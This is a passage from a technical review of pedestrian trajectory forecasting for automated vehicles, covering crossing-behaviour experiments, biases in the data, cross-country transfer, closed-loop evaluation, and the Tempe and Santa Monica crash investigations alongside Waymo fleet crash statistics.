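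Someone who has been behind the van all along is harder to forecast because the car has no earlier observations of her. If the woman steps out and the car's lidar detects her in two scans 0.1 seconds apart, with an error of 5 centimetres along each axis in each position, the error in her estimated velocity is 0.05 × √2 / 0.1 = 0.7 m/s, about half her walking speed. The car can locate her but can only roughly estimate her speed and direction. After 0.4 seconds, the error calculated from the first and last positions falls to 0.18 m/s, but in that time a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

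None of these methods forecasts a pedestrian's path before first detecting her. A planner can still slow down beside a van that might hide someone, without a forecast for a particular person. The behaviour of other road users may also indicate a hidden pedestrian, for instance when a driver in the next lane brakes for no visible reason. Neighbours could be more informative in this situation than in any other, but the usual tests cannot measure this because they score forecasts only for people who are already in the data.

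## Behaviour studies and the road users missing from the data

A pedestrian's decision about when to step off the kerb depends on the length of the next gap in traffic, whether the driver is slowing down, how long the pedestrian has waited and what the people nearby are doing. Researchers have measured these influences in virtual reality and on real streets, but most prediction models receive only a few of them as input. The experiments and the training data also contain little information about children, older people and disabled people.

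### Crossing in front of an automated shuttle

Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, tested whether knowing where people look improves forecasts. Fifty-one participants wore headsets and walked across a virtual street modelled on the shopping streets of Delft, in the Netherlands, while one or two driverless shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The street had no signals, crossings or lane markings. The team varied four conditions:

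- The shuttle either yielded, braking from 12 metres away, or drove on.
- A symbol on its windscreen either announced what it would do or was absent.
- The shuttle's direction of travel differed from the walker's by 45 degrees (coming from behind), 90 degrees or 135 degrees (coming from ahead).
- There was one shuttle, or there were two with a gap of three or five seconds between them.

These conditions make 36 combinations. Each participant completed 12 of them, which produced 537 usable trials.

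People crossed in front of the first shuttle in 98 per cent of trials when it yielded and in 30 per cent when it did not. The windscreen symbol made little difference, possibly because the braking was easy to see. Among people who let the first of two shuttles pass, 2 of 57 crossed in the three-second gap and 32 of 58 in the five-second gap.

Li and colleagues then trained an LSTM to forecast the next two seconds of each walk from the previous two. The basic version used the walker's path, speed and distance to the shuttles. Other versions added head direction, gaze direction or context (the four trial conditions). The table gives errors for a single forecast, using the best of the three encodings the team tried for head and gaze direction.

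| Inputs | ADE (cm) | FDE (cm) | Change in FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, speed and distance to shuttles | 7.09 | 23.90 | |
| With head direction | 6.91 | 23.19 | −2.96% |
| With gaze direction | 6.81 | 22.95 | −3.95% |
| With context | 6.90 | 22.66 | −5.17% |
| With gaze direction and context | 6.62 | 21.88 | −8.47% |

The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate ones, so gaze and context seem to provide largely different information. The gain is only two centimetres, partly because people don't move far in two seconds. Context made forecasts slightly worse up to one second ahead but improved them at 1.5 and two seconds. Context might therefore help more over the usual 4.8 seconds, but the study did not test this.

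A vehicle could not obtain all of this information on the road. The shuttle's decision on whether to yield is available to its own planner, but not to other cars nearby. Precise gaze measurements are rarely available outside experiments, although a vehicle's camera can estimate head direction, which gave about three-quarters of the improvement from gaze. Gaze helped most when the shuttle approached at 45 degrees and walkers had to turn to see it. A label recording only whether someone was looking at a shuttle, without the direction of their gaze, did not improve the forecasts.

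The exact percentages are uncertain. The test data come from about 15 people, and the significance tests treat trials by the same person as independent. For one of the other gaze encodings, the paper reports a final error of 23.32 centimetres in one table and 24.43 in another, a difference larger than the gain from gaze. Every version received the distance to the shuttles, so the experiment does not show how much a forecast improves when the model is given information about the vehicle's position.

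### Gaps in traffic

In another virtual-reality experiment, 60 people in Saarbrücken, Germany, and 60 in Tokyo crossed a two-lane road. Cars drove at 30 km/h with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, used the recordings to study which gaps people accept and whether a model trained on data from one country works in the other.

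Away from the zebra crossing, the median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both countries. At 30 km/h, a car 6.5 seconds away is 54 metres from the pedestrian, far outside the ten-metre neighbourhoods of some pedestrian models.

A pedestrian's recent history also affects which gap in traffic she accepts. Among the German participants, the average accepted gap fell from 6.2 to 5.5 seconds as the number of gaps they had let pass rose from two to five. Yet people who had waited longer accepted slightly larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cautious people both wait longer and insist on a larger gap. The median wait was 9.5 seconds in Germany and 12.7 in Japan, but forecasting models usually receive only one to five seconds of past movement, which is too short to show how many gaps a waiting pedestrian has already rejected.

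Walking speed should also affect the choice. A formula that Zhang and colleagues cite gives the shortest acceptable gap as

$$\text{gap}=\frac{L}{S}+F$$

where $L$ is the width of the road, $S$ is walking speed and $F$ is a safety margin in seconds. On a road seven metres wide, the first term is 9.3 seconds for someone walking at 0.75 m/s and 3.5 seconds at 2 m/s. In the German data, however, the average accepted gap differed by only one second between these speeds (6.2 against 5.2 seconds). Slow walkers may have accepted smaller margins, or they may have hurried once they were on the road, since the speeds come from before they stepped into it.

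### Following other people across

In half of the trials, virtual pedestrians crossed alongside the participant. When their leader chose a risky four-second gap, the German participants' median accepted gap fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5, but the lower quartile fell from 5.5 to 4.5 seconds. When the leader waited for a gap of 6.5 seconds, at least half of the participants in each country took a gap of exactly that length.

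Real companions also affect crossing. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, put two participants four metres apart in the same virtual street, with an automated vehicle approaching. The second person significantly changed how people moved while crossing. Standing further from the vehicle also affected how long participants waited before crossing and how they looked at the vehicle. But everyone completed 12 scenarios alone before six with a partner, and the vehicle yielded every time, so practice may explain part of the difference. Hübner, Baude and Bengler (2024), in *Pedestrian Groups Matter*, tested 42 participants and also found a significant effect when a simulated group stood at the roadside.

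This may be partly because people feel safer in a group. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles*, participants described waiting when others wait and crossing when others cross, because drivers can see a group more easily.

On real streets, whether pedestrians follow others across the road depends strongly on local habits. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) filmed pedestrians at signal-controlled crossings at three sites in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. Of 3,814 road crossings in Strasbourg, 41.9 per cent were on red, compared with 2.1 per cent of 1,631 in Nagoya. Among people who arrived while the light was red, the shares were 76.3 and 5.7 per cent. When someone else crossed on red, people in Strasbourg were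 twice as likely to follow. On green, the first person set off sooner in Strasbourg, but once someone had started, the others followed faster in Nagoya. The study covers only one city in each country, so the figures may not hold nationally.

The social forces and collision penalties in many pedestrian models mainly keep people apart, but these findings show that one person stepping off the kerb can draw others into the road. A network could learn this from examples, but it would need the state of the light and the traffic as inputs, as well as the neighbouring pedestrians. Without them, it could not predict whether others will follow someone who has just stepped out or stay where they are.

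### Children, older people and disabled people

The participants in the shuttle study were mostly university students aged 21 to 35, and all had normal mobility and normal or corrected vision. Their behaviour may not be a good guide to how slow walkers behave. An older woman walking at 0.8 m/s, for example, would need 8.75 seconds to cross a seven-metre road, which is longer than the longest gap between cars in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A model can estimate her speed from her track while she is walking. Once she stops at the kerb, a model with a short history has only her stationary positions, and may predict that she will accept a gap that suits the faster walkers in its training data.

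Researchers can measure such errors only if the data record which group each pedestrian belongs to. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes the usual format for pedestrian data as an identifier for each person, with positions and times. In the review by Golchoubian and colleagues, the class lists for Waymo, Argoverse, INTERACTION and Euro-PVI put all pedestrians into one class. Researchers would have to add labels to compare errors by age or disability, and the data may include too few people from some groups.

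Studies have measured an accuracy gap for children in detection rather than forecasting. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to a set of images and found that all 24 leading detectors missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight more recent detectors and found that all of them missed children significantly more often. It reports a miss rate 20.14 per cent higher for children, which probably means percentage points, since the fairness measure compares two rates.

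A child whom the detector misses gets no forecast, but these studies do not show whether forecasts are also worse for the children it detects. Children may change direction more suddenly than adults, or they may be easier to predict when they are holding an adult's hand. The forecasting benchmarks do not report errors by age group, so they neither confirm nor rule out either possibility.

The studies covered here do not report detection or forecasting errors for older people or wheelchair users, so we cannot tell whether forecasts are worse for these groups or equally good. There are still reasons to expect differences. For example, a wheelchair user cannot sidestep and may have to detour to a dropped kerb, so a model trained only on people walking could predict a path that the wheelchair user cannot take.

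Data collected to help disabled people do not necessarily fill this gap. *HEADS-UP* (2024) is a dataset for developing navigation aids for blind people, with more than 43,000 frames and about 1,000 pedestrian tracks. A camera on the wearer's head records other pedestrians, and the model forecasts their paths because they might collide with the wearer. A car instead needs a forecast of where the blind person will go, possibly while using a cane to find the kerb.

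### Cyclists and scooter riders

Cyclists are much better represented. Waymo, nuScenes and inD all label them separately. In the Waymo training experiment, the average error with all inputs was twice as high for cyclists as for pedestrians (1.26 against 0.63 metres).

A cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers 33 metres in eight seconds, while a pedestrian walking at 1.34 m/s covers 11. Relative to the distance travelled, the cyclist's error would be smaller, so the measured difference does not mean that the model is half as good at predicting cyclists' movements. However, the error in metres is what matters to a driver deciding whether to pass, because the gap beside a bicycle does not widen with its speed.

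Riders of e-scooters are harder to classify. The review by Golchoubian and colleagues lists Waymo's classes as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with no separate class for scooters. A person standing on an e-scooter looks much like a pedestrian, but at 20 km/h travels 27 metres in 4.8 seconds, while a walker covers six. If a dataset mixes the two, a model has to tell them apart by speed, which does not work while the rider is waiting.

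Even a system built for e-scooters may be tested only on pedestrians. *Active Collision Avoidance System for E-Scooters in Pedestrian Environment* (2023) predicts how people around a scooter will move. Its forecaster had an ADE of 0.71 metres and an FDE of 1.46 metres on the ETH/UCY recordings. The paper calls this highly accurate, but both published average errors for constant velocity on those recordings are lower. The test also cannot show how people react to a scooter, because the recordings contain no scooters.

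Some datasets cover dense mixed traffic. *TraPHic* (2018) introduced TRAF, a set of 50 videos from Asian cities with separate labels for pedestrians, scooters, motorcycles, rickshaws and several other classes. An average frame contains about 13 motor vehicles, five pedestrians and two bicycles. The scooters are probably motor scooters, so the data are of limited use for e-scooters. The more recent SinD recordings from China contain many bicycles and motorcycles at junctions with traffic lights, but they also do not show how well a model would forecast the path of an e-scooter rider on a pavement.

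### Informal crossing in India

At many Indian crossings, drivers rarely give way, and pedestrians step out, pause between vehicles, then go on or turn back. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of recordings from such streets, selected from more than 100 hours of driving. IDD-PeD covers about 5,000 pedestrians, by day and night, and labels whether each one interacted with the recording car.

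The team tested existing models on IDD-PeD and on two older datasets, PIE and JAAD, which were recorded on streets with more signals and marked crossings. The models used half a second of observations to forecast the next 1.5 seconds. The table gives mean squared errors in squared pixels.

| Model | Forecasts scored | PIE | JAAD | IDD-PeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTN | One | 444 | 1,005 | 1,652 |
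| BiTraP | Best of 20 | 102 | 222 | 338 |
| SGNet | Best of 20 | 88 | 197 | 310 |

SGNet's squared error was 3.5 times as high on IDD-PeD as on PIE. Measured as a square root, the typical error nearly doubled, from about 9 pixels to about 18.

Predictions of whether someone would cross also got worse. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher crossing probability to a randomly chosen person who crosses than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. PCPA, the best model on IDD-PeD, scored 0.71 there and 0.86 on PIE. Bokkasam and colleagues report a drop of up to 15 per cent, which matches this 15-point difference, but MaskPCPA fell 25 points, from 0.86 on PIE to 0.61 on IDD-PeD.

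Informal crossing is only one possible reason the models did worse on IDD-PeD than on PIE. The recording car is standing still in many PIE frames, whereas its median speed in IDD-PeD is 30 km/h, and a moving camera makes positions in pixels harder to predict. IDD-PeD has its own training and test sets, so the models apparently did worse even with local examples to learn from.

Comparisons within IDD-PeD avoid some of these problems, because the cameras and streets are similar.

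| Condition | SGNet | MTN |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction with the car → interaction | 227 → 581 | 1,328 → 2,668 |
| Signal or crosswalk present → absent | 281 → 329 | 1,215 → 1,765 |
| Pedestrian fully visible → partly hidden | 289 → 411 | 1,565 → 1,914 |
| Day → night | 330 → 301 | 1,633 → 1,704 |

Interaction with the car made the largest difference for both models. Some of this may be due to distance, since people who interact with a car are usually close to it, and an error of one metre covers twice as many pixels at 10 metres as at 20. Even so, forecasts were least accurate when the pedestrian and the driver were responding to each other, which fits the behaviour studies. The experiment does not show how much a better interaction model would help, because it did not compare versions with and without information about the car.

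### Forecasts in another country

Zhang and colleagues tested how well models transfer between countries by training them in one country and testing them in the other, using the virtual-reality crossings with a zebra crossing nearby. The models predicted the whole path across the road from the traffic gaps, the person's waiting time and similar measurements, without any past positions. A random forest, one of the methods compared, averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the ADE in metres, averaged over both directions of transfer.

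| Model | Information available | Same country | Other country | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Before stepping out | 1.088 | 1.448 | 33% |
| Random forest | Before stepping out | 0.730 | 0.904 | 24% |
| Neural network | Before stepping out | 0.681 | 0.831 | 22% |
| Linear regression | Up to stepping out | 0.454 | 0.527 | 16% |
| Random forest | Up to stepping out | 0.418 | 0.450 | 8% |
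| Neural network | Up to stepping out | 0.443 | 0.501 | 13% |

Part of the loss in accuracy came from a difference in how people used the zebra crossing. Among participants who did not use it, those in Germany tended to walk closer to it, while those in Japan went more directly across. For these direct crossings in Japan, the neural network's error in predictions made before the pedestrian stepped out was 0.68 metres with Japanese training data and 1.38 metres with German data. Much of this loss disappeared once the model also received information from the moment of stepping out, including the distance to the zebra crossing.

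The neural network's predictions of accepted gap size, however, transferred well, with error rising by only about 1 per cent in the other country. Training one model on both countries also gave better path forecasts than training a separate model for each. For forecasts using information from before the pedestrian stepped out, joint training cut the random forest's average error from 0.787 to 0.727 metres. Here, having more varied examples helped more than mixing two sets of habits hurt.

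One response to these problems is to use the simpler constant velocity model. It is not trained on data, so it cannot apply walking habits learned in Boston or Zurich to pedestrians in Delhi. It might also be fairer to people missing from the data used to train other models, since it extrapolates a wheelchair user's own speed and direction instead of applying patterns learned from people on foot. Uhlemann and colleagues found that it approximates most pedestrian movement well, though they conclude that it needs further inputs to reflect common behaviour.

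Linear regression had the largest percentage losses in the table, so simplicity alone does not make a model transfer well. But this is weak evidence against constant velocity, because linear regression also learns its weights from local data. Testing constant velocity would have required past positions and a model that extrapolates from them without learned weights.

The replayed drives in Tartu support the simple model more directly, since constant velocity beat four neural networks there. But those networks had been trained on data from pedestrian areas abroad, and were tested on road traffic with imperfect tracks as input. Snapshot, which was trained on road traffic, clearly beat constant velocity, but its test data came from the same six US cities as its training data.

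*TBD Pedestrian Data Collection* (2023) applied models trained on ETH/UCY to new recordings. Errors across all pedestrians were lower than on ETH/UCY, but those who moved at least a metre seem to have shown more behaviour unlike that in the training data. A dataset with many people standing still can therefore make transfer look easier than it is.

None of these studies trained a forecaster on roads in one country, tested it on roads in another and compared it there with a constant-velocity model. Such a test would separate the effect of local habits from the effect of differences between squares and streets.

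Even then, a constant-velocity model would be more accurate in some countries than in others. If a man walking towards a red light has not yet slowed down, the model predicts that he will continue into the road. That prediction will often be right in Strasbourg, where three-quarters of the people who arrived on red crossed on red, but usually wrong in Nagoya, where about one in 18 did.

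## Driving tests and crash investigations

More accurate forecasts make a vehicle safer only if they change how it drives. Wang and colleagues point out that better forecasts do not necessarily improve the whole driving system.

Suppose a woman is walking along the pavement, 0.3 metres from the edge of the traffic lane. One model's forecast is off by 0.5 metres along the pavement. Another's is off by 0.4 metres towards the road, which puts her just inside the lane. The second model has the lower ADE, but it makes the car brake for no reason. It is worse if she does step into the lane and the forecast keeps her on the pavement, because an error of 0.4 metres can then mean that the car doesn't brake.

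Displacement errors also ignore computing time. If a forecast arrives 0.3 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h has already travelled another four metres.

### Closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, evaluators compare forecasts with a recording, and the forecasts have no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the forecaster predicts where everyone will go, the planner uses the forecast to choose a speed and path, the simulator moves the car, and the next forecast starts from the new situation. Evaluators can then count collisions and measure hard braking and journey time.

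The results of simulated driving tests depend on how the simulated people behave. If they replay recorded paths, a pedestrian who waited for the original car will also wait for a simulated car that has stopped to let her cross. A model therefore can't score better by predicting how a real pedestrian would respond to the stopped car. If the simulated people react, models score better by predicting the simulator's rules, which may differ from how real people behave.

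In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran a closed-loop test on 9,059 driving scenarios from nuScenes. They connected three forecasters (MTR, AutoBots and Wayformer) to the same planner, which received six forecasts for each road user. The overall driving score combined collisions, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and travel time.

They then calculated the correlation between forecast accuracy and driving performance across scenarios. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. A useful measure of forecast accuracy should correlate positively with overall driving performance and negatively with collisions.

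| Measure of the forecasts | Compared with | MTR | AutoBots | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (lower ADE) | Overall driving | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Accuracy (lower ADE) | Collisions | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Spread | Overall driving | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | Overall driving | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Combined score | Collisions | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

The car drove worse in scenarios where the forecasts were more accurate, and accuracy had almost no relation to collisions. The correlations compare scenarios that differ in more than forecast accuracy, so they do not mean that improving a forecaster makes driving worse. At a congested junction, for example, everyone moves slowly, so errors in metres are small but driving is difficult, while on an open road errors are larger and driving is easy. A fairer test would run two forecasters of different accuracy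 through the same scenarios and compare the driving.

Da and colleagues' combined score rests on the idea that a planner needs a range of possible futures in dangerous scenes and a precise forecast in simple ones:

$$\text{score}=P_c\,D-(1-P_c)\,\text{ADE}$$

Here $P_c$ is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and $D$ measures the area over which the forecasts spread. A set of forecasts with a $D$ of 0.5 and an ADE of 0.4 metres scores 0.41 if $P_c$ is 0.9 and −0.31 if it is 0.1. Part of the score's correlation with driving may therefore come from the network's ability to recognise critical scenes rather than from the quality of the forecasts.

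The combined score is the only measure in the table whose correlations have the right sign in every column, but they are weak. Squaring them shows that the score accounts for only 3 to 7 per cent of the variation in overall driving. Forecasts can also score well by scattering implausibly, and Da and colleagues suggest preventing this with a limit based on how far a road user could travel. The results cover only one planner and do not separate pedestrians from vehicles.

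The method for scoring driving comes from an earlier closed-loop study, *What truly matters in trajectory prediction for autonomous driving?* (2023). Da and colleagues cite that study for the criticism that error measures ignore the planner's decisions, and *Beelines* (2020) for the criticism that these measures align poorly with safety and comfort. Accuracy still matters, because a planner cannot avoid someone whose path the forecaster gets badly wrong, but a lower average error is weak evidence that the car will drive better.

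### The robot that cannot find a path

Forecasts can also make a vehicle too cautious. Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement four metres wide, and someone is walking towards it down the middle. The standard deviation of the person's predicted sideways position grows by 0.25 metres every second. After four seconds, a region extending two standard deviations to each side covers the whole pavement. If the planner is programmed to avoid that region, the robot stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

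More accurate forecasts would help, but they would not be enough in a crowd. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot 0.6 metres wide, with a gap of 0.5 metres between them. If they stay on course, the robot cannot fit through, however precisely that course is forecast. But each person might step 0.2 metres aside as the robot approaches, which would widen the gap to 0.9 metres. A forecasting model that ignores the robot's effect on people cannot predict this, so the planner treats the way as blocked.

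Forecasts that depend on the vehicle's planned motion are meant to solve this problem. The planner can use them to predict how people will respond if the vehicle keeps moving slowly to the right, and can find that a path is likely to open. This is one of the best practical arguments for interaction modelling, because the benefit could be large even if the average displacement error barely changes.

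The planner becomes dangerous if it starts to rely on people giving way. If 95 per cent of people step aside, a robot that meets 200 people a day will meet ten who don't. These may include people looking at their phones, blind people, and wheelchair users with no room to move over. In Li and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, some people crossed in front of a shuttle that did not yield, so a planner that predicted everyone would wait would sometimes have been wrong.

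A planner can reduce the risk by using pedestrians' predicted response to choose a path, but keeping the vehicle slow enough to stop if they respond differently. This is easier for a robot than for a car. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops in about 0.6 metres, so it can move forward to test whether people make room. A car at 50 km/h needs 14 metres to stop, so it cannot safely do the same.

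### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline of the car's forecasts before the crash.

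The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 71 km/h when its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system kept tracking her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
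| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system based each forecast on the object's past positions and on a typical goal for its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that the pedestrian was moving across the road and treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same long enough to build up some history, the system still predicted that she would move along the lane, because of the goal it assumed.

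The system assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict from their velocity that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians.

The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away, and signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing, but the reservation had brick paving that looked like a path. The city later replaced the paving with rocks. Assuming that people cross at crosswalks may lower a model's average error, but this assumption helps least when someone crosses elsewhere.

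Interaction modelling would probably have made little difference. The NTSB's account mentions no road user except the approaching car that might have affected the woman's path. She was walking steadily across the road, so a constant velocity forecast based on her full track would probably have placed her in the car's lane.

An earlier warning would have left enough room to stop. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with a limit on how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

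### Braking and supervision in Tempe

The wrong forecasts only partly explain the crash. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert during that second.

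Once the second had passed, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It began doing this 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

If the system had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, the impact speed would have fallen to about 28 km/h. But the system limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h. A safer braking design would therefore have needed to relax the limit as well as remove the one-second delay.

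Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's safety systems available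 during automated driving and put a second operator in each car.

### A child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child was out of view until just before the crash. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and ran or walked quickly across the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 27 km/h. The child reported minor injuries.

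Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked to below 10 km/h before contact. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, slowing to that speed would take about 0.7 seconds. That left a forecaster little time to estimate the child's speed and direction.

The car's speed before detection may have mattered more than the forecast. A car travelling at 25 km/h would have stopped before reaching the child if it had begun braking at the same distance and braked just as hard. The crash happened where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h), about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone.

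The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also opened an investigation. NHTSA (2026) reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A planner could slow down in response to these, as it could beside a van that might hide someone.

Waymo also used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h), according to *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* (Wessling, 2026). The estimate depends on the speed and reaction time assumed for the human, who might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause.

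### Injury crashes across a fleet

Single crashes can show how a system fails, but not how often. Waymo publishes crash totals for its driverless cars, which had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) by June 2026. It compares them with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same cities, leaving out freeways and adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. The human figures also include an estimate of unreported injury crashes.

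The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas, also leaving out freeways, but did not adjust for unreported human crashes. In the table, "expected" means the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

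| Source | Distance | Crashes counted | Pedestrian crashes, actual / expected | Cyclist crashes, actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million miles | Those with a reported injury | 7 / 93 | 9 / 65 |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million miles | Those a person would probably report to police | 1 / 4.2 | 3 / 2.5 |

Waymo had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists than expected. The expected numbers include an adjustment that assumes 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without it, they would fall to about 63 crashes with pedestrians and 44 with cyclists, and Waymo's rates would still be 89 and 80 per cent lower.

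Teoh and colleagues found 68 per cent fewer crashes overall, but their data contain too few pedestrian and cyclist crashes to support separate conclusions about either group. For pedestrians, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 97 per cent below the human drivers' rate to 69 per cent above it. For cyclists, it runs from 62 per cent below to more than three times as high. These results neither confirm nor contradict Waymo's larger totals.

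Both comparisons rely on mileage supplied by Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can have a lower crash rate and still make mistakes that an attentive driver would avoid.

Waymo's totals include crashes regardless of who was at fault, but only if its car made contact. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls without touching it, the injury does not count. Crash data for human drivers have the same gap, so the omission does not necessarily favour Waymo, but it excludes some of the harm that a bad forecast could cause.

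A driverless car can also be involved in a crash it did not start. Teoh and colleagues identified 20 police-reportable collisions between automated cars from all companies and vulnerable road users, including motorcyclists. The automated car was the striking vehicle in only three. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Police said he had been crossing outside a crosswalk, according to Ardary's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026). A forecast of his walking path would not have shown where the first impact would throw him.

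These totals cannot isolate the effect of interaction modelling. Waymo's cars also differ from human drivers in their sensors, reaction times and choice of speed, and neither comparison includes a version of the software without such modelling. Testing such a version on public roads would be risky and slow. At a rate of seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, reliably detecting even a doubling would take roughly a billion miles with each version. Closed-loop simulation could compare the two versions much sooner, if the simulated pedestrians react to the car as real ones do.
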